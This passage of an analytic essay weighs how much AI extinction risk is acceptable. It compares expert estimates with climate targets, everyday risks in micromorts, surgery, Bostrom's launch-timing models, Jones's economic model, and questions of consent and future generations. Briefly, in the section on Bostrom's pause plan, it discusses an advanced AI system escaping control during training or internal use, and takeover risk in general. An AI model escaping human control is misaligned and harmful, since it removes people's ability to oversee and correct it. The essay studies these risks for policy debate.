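Weitzman mentioned "runaway computer systems" in passing as one of the few dangers that might compare with climate change, and Nordhaus briefly listed "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that deserve attention. Their dispute matters most to people who think the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny, and Hubinger's estimate is too high to count as a tail risk. With V at only 100, the formula implies that people should give up about half of a year's consumption to remove a 1.05% risk of extinction in that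 year.

### Whether governments chose these odds

The Paris Agreement doesn't specify a probability. The IPCC's 67% closely matches its definition of "likely", a word it uses to express scientific confidence, so the number looks more like a convention than a judgement about how much danger is tolerable. Governments approve the panel's summaries line by line, so they know the odds, but approving a description of a path doesn't mean they have decided that its risk is acceptable.

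The odds also depend on what is still feasible. In September 2026 UNEP declared that the most stringent paths available around the time of the Paris Agreement were no longer achievable (Health Policy Watch, *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*). In its October report, UNEP adopted new paths that exclude implausibly fast changes (summary in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). The best of them has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, compared with about 1.6°C for the earlier paths. UNEP kept roughly the same probability and raised the temperature because decades of delay had made the safer options unachievable.

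Governments are responsible for much of that delay, so their conduct is better evidence of how much risk they tolerate than their target is. Over the past decade, emissions rose in 124 countries and fell in 63. But a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and receives only a small share of the benefit. As with nuclear weapons, governments may therefore fail to act because each has little incentive to act alone, as well as because they accept the risk.

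It is also unclear whether governments understood the worst outcomes well enough to accept them. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues complained that researchers had neglected catastrophic warming, and called for studies of how it might cause mass deaths or set off conflicts and financial crises that spread between countries. Scientists who have warned about these outcomes generally want governments to make them less likely. In a 2017 announcement republished by Desdemona Despair, the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan compared a 5% chance of catastrophic warming to a one-in-20 chance that a plane will crash, and said nobody would board it. Axios used almost the same comparison against AI in 2026.

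### How far AI resembles the climate

A one-in-three chance of missing 2°C and a 10% chance of extinction are probabilities of very different events. A world that misses the target may warm by 2.1°C, which is worse than 1.9°C but not a different kind of disaster. Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe by 2120, the same as his estimate for nuclear war. Per year, that is about a thousandth of Hubinger's estimate. Even if 6°C of warming were certain to kill everyone, a 3% chance of reaching it over two centuries would mean an extinction risk of about 0.015% a year, roughly a seventieth of Hubinger's figure.

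No public has voted on a tolerable risk from either climate change or AI. Climate policy is, if anything, further ahead, because governments have at least agreed on a limit and UNEP reports every year on how far they are from meeting it.

A more important difference is that governments can no longer choose a climate risk of zero. Past emissions have already warmed the planet, and fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, so abandoning them overnight would kill many people. Nobody yet depends on superintelligence for food or heating. Developers who decided not to build it would give up its possible benefits but avoid all of the risk that Hubinger describes.

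Climate policy also leaves time to correct mistakes. The IPCC projected 3.2°C of warming by 2100 under the policies in place at the end of 2020, and UNEP now projects 2.8°C. Progress can reverse, and Rogelj blames policy roll-backs in the United States for most of the worsening in the outlook since 2025. Still, UNEP estimates that five more years of emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by only about 0.1°C, so a government that follows a mistaken policy for five years can usually limit the damage afterwards.

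Weitzman warned against relying too much on this, because the climate takes centuries to respond fully to the gases already in the air. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and UNEP is unsure whether that is possible. Melting ice sheets may not recover even if temperatures fall.

AI developers can also correct some mistakes, when a weaker model's misbehavior reveals a problem before a stronger model exists. But if the main danger is a one-off risk from the first system that people cannot control, the evidence that would justify a correction may arrive too late for anyone to act on it. Christiano estimates a 15% chance of irreversible loss of control over three years, a period in which continued emissions would add less than a tenth of a degree to peak warming.

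## Driving, smoking and other everyday dangers

People decide for themselves whether to smoke, ski or ride a motorcycle, whereas governments set climate policy. A defender of AI development can argue that many people already accept a sizeable chance of death for benefits much smaller than those AI might bring.

Setting a risk beside a familiar one, such as driving, also makes its size easier to grasp. Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988), in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual for managers of chemical plants, observe that most people know how long three feet is but have little feel for a lifetime risk of 0.047. Econlib, an economics website, argues that many of the dangers people have begun to worry about are smaller than they think, and mentions lightning alongside the cancer risk from tap water.

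### A year's risk in micromorts

Analysts often measure everyday dangers in micromorts. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a risk of 1.05% a year is

0.0105 × 1,000,000 = 10,500 micromorts a year

or about 29 a day. On Hubinger's estimate, everyone alive bears this risk.

NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, puts American road deaths in 2025 at 36,640 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. In a population of about 342 million, that is 107 micromorts each. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* ranks British roads fourth safest among 36 countries for 2024. TRL (2026), a transport research company, reports a final official count of 1,538 British road deaths for 2025, or 23 micromorts each in a population of roughly 67.5 million. Hubinger's estimate for AI is about 100 times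 the American figure and 460 times the British one.

The risk from smoking is much closer to Hubinger's estimate. *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990) gives a lifetime risk of 88,000 deaths per million people who smoke a pack a day for 20 years, or 4,400 micromorts for each year of smoking. Smoking kills about half of the people who never quit, which averages 10,000 micromorts a year over 50 years. Hubinger's estimate therefore puts everyone, including children, at about the same yearly risk as a lifelong smoker. But smoking usually kills in middle or old age. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average, while a child who died in an AI catastrophe would lose far more.

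| Risk | Micromorts per person per year |
|---|---|
| Hubinger's estimate for AI | 10,500 |
| Lifelong smoking | about 10,000 |
| Death from any cause, average American | about 9,000 |
| A pack a day for 20 years (Slovic and colleagues) | 4,400 |
| AI experts' median for extinction by AI, 2022 | 390 |
| American roads, 2025 (NHTSA) | 107 |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction by AI, 2022 | 50 |
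| British roads, 2025 (TRL) | 23 |
| Russell's limit for AI | 0.01 |

If Hubinger is right, AI more than doubles the average American's chance of dying in a given year. The comparison with driving is more useful to people with lower estimates. By the superforecasters' estimate, for example, a road accident is twice as likely to kill an American this year as AI is. That reassures only people who accept the risk of driving and think this commits them to accepting an equal risk from AI.

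### Starr's attempt to read acceptance from behaviour

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, used accident records to study which risks people accept. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), he argued that society arrives at an acceptable balance of benefit and danger by trial and error. He plotted the death rates of various activities against their benefits in dollars, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary risks. He concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also thought that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, and that people judge other dangers against the risk of death from disease.

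The first conclusion counts heavily against AI, since most people have not chosen its risks. If smokers willingly accept a risk of 10,000 micromorts a year, Starr's ratio would allow only about 10 from a danger that others impose on them. But the third-power rule favours AI, because a technology with ten times the benefit could carry 1,000 times the risk, which would cancel the penalty for being involuntary.

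Neither rule is reliable. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to Starr's data. Starr had based the third-power pattern partly on miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour as ordinary pay for the job, the relationship became linear. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For involuntary ones, it was the sixth power after they removed natural hazards, which Starr had charted without assigning them any benefit. Depending on the curve, a tenfold benefit could justify anything from ten to a million times the risk.

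The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also crossed, so no single ratio separates them. Only three points remained on the involuntary curve, and two of these were cars and airliners, which many people would call voluntary. Moving one point could change the result greatly, and a point's position depended on how the benefit was valued. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave $100.

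They also doubted that taking part in an activity shows that people accept its risks. Starr noted that Americans took up driving as it became safer. Their incomes rose about fourfold over the same period, so many may have started driving because they could afford to. Later writers often dropped the caveats Starr had attached to these results.

Starr's method also led to a proposed risk limit for nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) quotes a recommended upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, which Starr considered a normally accepted risk of routine living. That is 100 micromorts a year, close to the current risk on American roads and about a hundredth of Hubinger's estimate. Khlaaf and West regard existential risk from AI as speculative and focus more on who sets the limit. By their account, Starr thought technologists in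 a democracy should measure risks and leave decisions about them to others. They accuse AI developers of making those decisions themselves.

### Asking people what they accept

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues used a more direct method. They asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated the risks and others the benefits. All of them then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. They also scored each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people take it voluntarily and whether it kills many people at once.

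In about half of their judgements, participants said an activity should be safer. This contradicts Starr's assumption that society has accepted existing risks. Participants allowed somewhat more risk for activities they considered more beneficial, but the correlation was weak (0.31 to 0.42).

The nine characteristics fell into two groups, which the researchers called "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dread risk covers dangers that are catastrophic, likely to be fatal and frightening at a gut level. Unknown risk covers dangers that are new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood. In later studies, lack of control also counted towards dread risk.

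Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans from more varied backgrounds (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The participants ranked the risks in much the same order, and dread had become more important. But they considered only 26% of the risks too high, and the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. They rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list, yet on average judged their current risk about right. Both samples were small, so neither survey is a reliable guide to public opinion. Together the surveys make it hard to argue that people accept more risk whenever the benefit is larger.

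Participants in 2013 who had rated benefits wanted cars to be about five times safer on average, and those who had rated risks wanted them to be about eight times safer. Applied to today's American roads, those factors give a limit of 14 to 23 micromorts a year. British roads are already at the upper end of that range, so the demand is realistic. An AI risk equal to the current danger of American roads would be several times too high by the participants' own standard for driving.

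Participants saw driving as more voluntary than not, but much less voluntary than skiing. On a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), skiing scored 1.6, cars 3.0 and nuclear power 5.1. Nuclear power also scored much higher than cars for dread and lower for control. Neither survey asked about superintelligence, but it would be a new technology that might kill everyone and that bystanders couldn't control, so it has nearly all the features that made participants wary.

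People disagree about whether policy should give weight to dread. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff describes an argument that doing so is irrational. When he was writing, British train accidents killed about six passengers a year, and road accidents killed 3,500 people. A proposed rail safety system would have cost nearly £100 million per passenger's life saved, although officials normally valued preventing a death at about £1 million. Spending the money on road safety could have saved far more people.

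Wolff replies that this proves irrationality only if preventing deaths is the sole aim of safety policy. Reducing fear might be another aim, and Wolff thinks the cause of a danger matters too. By the same reasoning, a person who tolerates 107 micromorts from traffic can consistently object to 50 from AI companies, though their fear of AI may still be unfounded.

### Which comparisons audiences reject

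Covello and colleagues ranked risk comparisons by how well they expected a plant's neighbours to receive them. The top rank includes comparisons with an official standard or with other estimates of the same risk. The second includes comparing the risk of acting with the risk of not acting, as Bostrom does for superintelligence, and the fourth includes weighing risks against benefits. The fifth and lowest rank is for comparisons between unrelated risks. Their standard example is a manager who tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than driving to the meeting or smoking a cigarette during the break.

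They expected this comparison to provoke outrage because it seems to imply that a smaller risk must be more acceptable, and that anyone who drives or smokes has lost the right to object to the plant. The first implication is bad reasoning whatever the audience feels, because it ignores benefits, choice and control. The second is worse, because a driver who accepts the danger of a trip to work has not agreed to an equal danger from someone else's factory or AI model.

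The ranking was based on experience rather than experiments. In its first test, described in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's sample statements and found no correlation between their judgements and the ranks. Johnson (2003) noted in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* that nobody else had tested the ranking by then.

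Slovic and colleagues were surprised that people in that study had rated comparisons of unrelated risks fairly well. They suggested this was because the imagined meeting was calm and the speaker in the sample statement claimed only to put the risk in perspective, not to show that it was acceptable.

They then described their own experiment, a mock trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All 117 participants learned that three years at the school carried a lifetime risk of 0.23 deaths per million. Of those who heard only this, 54% found the company guilty. Another group also saw a table in which smoking, diet drinks and peanut butter were all far more dangerous, and heard an expert call the school's risk very small. In that group, 30% voted guilty. A third group received the same table and testimony, but also heard a second expert object that accepting one risk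 doesn't make a lower one acceptable, especially for children who have no choice. Of this group, 52% voted guilty.

The trial was artificial and the groups were small, but it suggests a comparison with everyday risks can be very persuasive until someone challenges it. Sandman wrote in 2001 that later research had not supported all of the manual's conclusions, but he stood by its warning about the worst comparisons.

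### Scattered deaths and a single catastrophe

Micromorts measure the danger to one person, not how many people could die together. Suppose that next year a new hazard gives each of the world's eight billion people a separate 1.05% chance of dying, much as drivers run separate risks of crashing. About 84 million people would die, and because the deaths are independent, the total would almost certainly be within 30,000 of that. The year would be horrifying, with the new hazard killing more people than everything else combined, but almost 99% of people would survive the hazard. About 130 million babies are born each year, so the population would shrink only slightly.

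Suppose instead that a single event has a 1.05% chance of killing everyone and an almost 99% chance of killing nobody. Each person still faces 10,500 micromorts, and the expected deaths are still 84 million.

In a smaller example from *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. Each has an expected toll of one death, but there can be moral reasons to consider one more serious than the other. Those who favour precaution give priority to preventing the large, unlikely accident. Others hold that policy should save as many lives as possible on average, so they treat the two alike. A person could even prefer the risk of a single catastrophe to scattered deaths, because the scattered deaths are certain to leave millions of families grieving.

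When deaths are scattered through a population, the survivors can raise the orphans, keep institutions going and have children of their own. They can also make the hazard less deadly. American road deaths fell from 42,721 in 2022 to 36,640 in 2025. Engineers can study each crash to help prevent others, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

For a person who cares only about their own survival, a 1.05% chance of death is equally bad whether it comes from cigarettes or from a machine that would kill everybody else too. If they gladly run that risk for the pleasure of smoking, they can consistently run it for the chance of a cure for cancer. This reasoning is sound, and a policy that counted only each person's own chance of survival would have to treat the two cases the same. The disagreement is about the effects on other people and the world, which are the only difference between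 the cases.

Most people care about more than that. A parent who rides a motorcycle may refuse to put the whole family at the same risk in one vehicle, because they want their children to outlive them. A smoker who accepts 10,000 micromorts a year accepts them only for themselves, just as a patient's consent to an operation covers nobody else.

Even for a purely selfish person, 10,500 micromorts is a lot to accept. At the British value of £1 million for preventing a death, each micromort is worth £1, so AI would have to bring that person benefits worth £10,500 a year. American estimates from the same period, which Wolff says average $7 million, raise this to $73,500. Both valuations are meant for small risks, and people usually want more compensation per micromort as the risk grows.

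## Risky surgery and the lives lost by waiting

Lifelong smokers give up about ten years of life for the pleasure of smoking, whereas Bostrom argues that people who accept the danger of superintelligence stand to gain more years of life. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year, and everyone alive today will eventually die too unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that does what people want would cure diseases, reverse ageing and help protect humanity from other dangers.

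Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, who can expect to live for only a few more months. The disease is unlikely to kill the patient on any particular day, but the danger adds up. Bypass surgery brings a much higher risk of immediate death and, if it succeeds, many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which several writers, including Russell, have used for AI development. Unlike refusing to play roulette, declining superintelligence doesn't keep a person safe, because they still die of something else.

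The argument takes a person-affecting view, and Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work.

### The 97% threshold

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He assumes superintelligence could let medicine keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1 / 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

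Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

A smaller gain lowers the threshold. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the average person would have 60 years left instead of 40, and x would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. That is still more than three times Hubinger's estimate. To justify a 10% risk by this rule, AI would only have to raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 44.4.

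These averages hide large differences between people. With a gain of 20 years, the threshold is 25% for someone who has 60 years left and 67% for someone who has 10. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would also favour an earlier date.

The rule also treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Few people would agree to a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, although it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. A later version of Bostrom's model allows for this with a curve from health economics in which each extra year is worth slightly less than the one before. The curve lowers the threshold from 97% to about 93% for fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, and from 33% to 26% for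 the 20-year gain.

### How long to wait

A heart patient may be able to postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom adds this option by supposing that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Let p be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful launch (1/1,400). The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is then

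t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

and if the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Putting this t back into the formula for the risk shows how much danger remains at the best launch date:

remaining risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This level does not depend on the starting risk. People should therefore wait until the risk falls to this level, or launch immediately if it is already lower. The table shows the results of both formulas.

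| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 1 month | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |

The 97% threshold applies only if safety doesn't improve during the wait. If research cuts the risk by a fifth each year, the threshold is about 10%, which is also Hubinger's estimate. The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

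However, the model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of one in 40 a year means that 200 million of today's eight billion people die in the first year, or about 550,000 a day. That is more than three times the 170,000 daily deaths cited at the start of the argument. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so most people alive today will survive the next decade or two. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, the threshold for 20% yearly progress falls from 10% to about 3%, and a 10% risk justifies a wait of roughly five years instead of one month. That still fits Bostrom's conclusion that the best delay is usually less than ten years.

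He also considers people who value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it, so centuries of extra life lose most of their value. With no safety progress, the threshold then drops from 97% to 44%. With 20% progress, it drops from 9.8% to 8.7%, which means a somewhat later launch. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 14%, and the same impatience favours an earlier launch because people don't want to wait for the improvement. No improvement in the quality of life could raise the threshold above 20%.

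In the most detailed version, researchers make their fastest progress on safety just after they have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can finally study the system itself. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid gains, then about a year of fast ones, then a slowdown. A pause at that stage therefore improves safety more than an equally long pause earlier. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the system, then delay full deployment for months or perhaps a few years, and longer if safety tests keep failing.

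This plan works only if the system can do little harm while developers are studying it. If it could escape control during training or internal use, a pause before deployment would come too late. The tests in the model usually detect a system that is almost certain to be catastrophic, but they are too crude to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and many of the thresholds lie in that range.

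Bostrom also sees practical obstacles to a pause. A leading company could pause on its own, but its lead over competitors may be only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but it might drive the work into military or secret programmes, or become permanent. He therefore says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Wealth and knowledge as benefits

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in 2024, the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

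yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. At first the left side is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than 10%. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and a year of life becomes worth more. The AI should stop when the value of a year reaches ten years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The AI should then run for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and the AI should run for only four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 12%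 and the AI should never run.

Jones then replaces the yearly risk with a one-off risk at launch, and allows that AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

| Value of γ | 10% growth only | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% |

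With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7%. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more because their value is not limited in this way. The years of life that medicine adds also directly offset those that extinction would take away. A 10% risk is too high for growth alone unless γ is close to 1, but it is acceptable in every row if AI also halves the death rate. The economic case for accepting Hubinger's risk therefore depends mostly on medicine.

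Another problem is deciding whose γ should count. Jones points out in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries might also accept more risk than people in rich ones, because extra income is worth more to them.

Jones's model leaves out waiting for safer AI. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and using their view would lower all the limits in the table.

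Some people would take a risk for the sake of knowledge. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed the "Faust parameter". He defined it as the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02", which would mean 160 million expected deaths if the catastrophe were extinction.

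In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that this figure was the level of risk he would tolerate, though some readers had taken it for his estimate of the danger. His separate estimate of the danger happened to be about the same. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

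### Operations that surgeons perform

Bypass surgery kills about 2% of patients in American hospitals, so a 10% risk would be about five times as high. Surgeons accept even higher risks in emergencies. Roughly a third of patients die after emergency repair of a ruptured abdominal aorta, but almost all would die without it, usually within hours or days. Surgeons are far more cautious with healthy people. Living kidney donors, who gain no medical benefit, face about a 1 to 3 in 10,000 risk of death.

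The average person in Bostrom's model is healthy enough to live another 40 years, so they don't face the same urgency as his heart patient. A fairer comparison would be a healthy 33-year-old considering an experimental operation against ageing. Some people might accept a one-in-ten chance of dying for a chance to live 1,400 years, and no existing operation offers anything similar. But they would have good reason to ask whether the surgeon could make the operation safer in the next five years.

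Surgeons can also support their numbers with death counts from a very large number of bypass operations and with randomised trials from the 1970s and 1980s that compared surgery with drugs. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so both the 10% risk and the 1,400-year reward are guesses.

Some patients have to be the first to undergo a new operation. Surgeons around the world transplanted about 100 hearts in 1968, the year after the first human heart transplant. Most of the patients died within months, and nearly all hospitals stopped doing the operation. A few teams kept studying how to prevent rejection, and transplants became widespread in the 1980s with better anti-rejection drugs. About nine in ten patients now survive the first year. Surgeons could learn from their failures because each one killed a single patient, but nobody could try again if the first launch of superintelligence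 failed in the way Hubinger fears.

### Permission to operate

Surgeons normally need the patient's permission, and that permission covers nobody else. Häggström illustrates the problem with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close family members. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Saving five minutes is a trivial benefit, so the example isn't a reply to Bostrom, who thinks the benefits of AI are enormous. But the driver does ask the passenger before taking the risk, unlike AI developers, who haven't asked the people they may endanger.

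Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström would accept a solid majority of the world's population. That is weaker than the medical standard, since a majority of patients cannot consent to surgery on the rest. It is closer to how democracies impose risks on their citizens, though no worldwide vote has ever been held.

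Readers of the web forum where Bostrom posted the paper similarly objected that his patient seems to have no say in the operation. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. This is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but it doesn't give any AI company the authority to act on the result.

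Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He expects that an average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, and evidence in Bostrom's own paper suggests that guessing on other people's behalf is unreliable. In a study Bostrom cites, hospital patients aged 80 or over were asked how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated the patients' reluctance to give up time.

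He uses this study to show that old people still value living longer, which supports the case for life extension. The study also suggests that they are cautious with the time they have, and that the way to find out what they would risk is to ask them.

Medicine allows some exceptions. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, because they can presume the patient would agree. In 2000 an English court went further and authorised surgeons to separate conjoined twins, known as Jodie and Mary, against their parents' wishes. The operation was certain to kill Mary, but without it both girls would probably have died within months. Surgeons separated them, and Jodie survived.

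This case is the nearest medical precedent for Bostrom's argument, since the judges allowed an operation that killed one person because both would have died without it. But death was close, the doctors were confident that Jodie could survive, and the court had no stake in the outcome. The decision to launch superintelligence is different because most people alive today have decades left and can say for themselves what they want, and the companies that would launch it expect to profit.

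### People not yet born

Everyone alive today will die, but old age will not end humanity, because more than twice as many people are born each year as die. The disease in Bostrom's analogy therefore kills each patient without ending the species, whereas a failed operation would kill the patients and end the species too.

Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom leaves out future people, because Bostrom's earlier work on their importance helped found longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. On the forum, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it may be part of a more plausible position. He added that voters and governments usually put little weight on people who might exist thousands of years from now.

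Critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends as long as everyone now alive has a good life. They pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Other readers defended Bostrom by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants who were asked in the plainest way did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

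Even a small concern for future people can change the result. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic model favours launching at once. People willing to make this sacrifice could instead wait about six and a half years, which would halve the risk to 5%.

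Another reader objected to the 97% threshold by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. By that reasoning, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. The reader expected almost everyone to find the first deal horrifying, and argued that the second is worse because the survivors of the first could have children and rebuild.

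Bostrom replied that the 97% means only that, under the model's assumptions, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk up to that level, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to progress. The reader accepted the first point but said the objection applied to the later models too, because they also support launching at high levels of risk. For example, if a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is after about nine years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32%.

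Concern for the future can favour either caution or risk, depending on whether AI improves health. When Jones gives later generations more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI does nothing for health. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation benefits from longer lives. This result assumes that the choice is between launching now and never having the medicine. If a safer launch 20 years later could bring the same medicine, people born after that would lose almost nothing by waiting.

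### Cures without superintelligence

The investor Marc Andreessen made the case against delay in much harsher terms in an October 2023 manifesto. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). A delay could lead to deaths, but he leaves out the lives it could save by reducing the risk of extinction. If superintelligence would have ended all deaths from the day of its launch, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths. But if the same delay reduced the chance of extinction by 0.8 percentage points, it would save slightly more lives than that in expectation.

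Drug regulators already face this choice. They keep new medicines off the market for years while companies test them, and some patients die waiting. Few people call that murder, because untested drugs can kill too. Some countries let dying patients try an unapproved drug, but those patients risk only their own lives.

A commentary in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. Many useful medical systems are far from superintelligent. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a randomised trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening among about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening without raising more false alarms, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings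 were 12% less common with AI, though this could be due to chance.

The AI in the trial was specialised software for reading breast scans, so a pause in building the most powerful general models need not have stopped it. But the trial measured detection, not survival, and better screening is a tiny benefit compared with ending ageing. Supporters of rapid development can fairly say that no specialised tool has come close to what they hope superintelligence will do. General models may also speed up the research that produces specialised tools. If they do, a pause would slow medical progress even if it exempted medicine.

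Forum readers objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely other research is to lengthen lives over the next few decades. He examines what would follow from such a breakthrough but leaves its probability out of the main results. Global life expectancy at birth rose by about six years between 2000 and 2019 without superintelligence, although much of that gain came from saving children rather than slowing ageing.

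Bostrom agreed on the forum that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said it had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come late. If ordinary medicine doubled the average remaining life to 80 years, the simple threshold for acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%. But with safety research cutting the risk by 20% a year, the level at which to launch would fall by half, from 10% to 5%. Bostrom suggests that if people confidently expected a treatment to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most people alive today could expect to live until it arrived.

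## Whether AI adds to humanity's other risks or reduces them

Old age does not threaten the survival of the human species. Anyone who justifies the risk of superintelligence for the sake of the species has to point to dangers that could cause human extinction and that superintelligence would remove, such as engineered plagues, nuclear war or weapons nobody has invented yet.

Russell treats AI as an addition to humanity's other dangers, so his limit of 1 in 100 million a year largely leaves out the possibility that AI could reduce them. On the opposing view, humanity runs the risk of superintelligence once, at launch, and a system that does what people want would then protect them from most other dangers. Someone who holds this view can accept a risk millions of times above Russell's limit and still believe that the launch makes humanity safer.

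### Trading one risk for another

*Risk vs. Risk* (1995), by the policy scholars John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, analyses risk-risk trade-offs, in which reducing one risk raises or prolongs another. Chlorine in drinking water, for example, kills the germs that cause typhoid and cholera but also forms by-products that may cause cancer. If a water company considered only the cancer risk and stopped using chlorine, infections would probably kill far more people than the cancers had.

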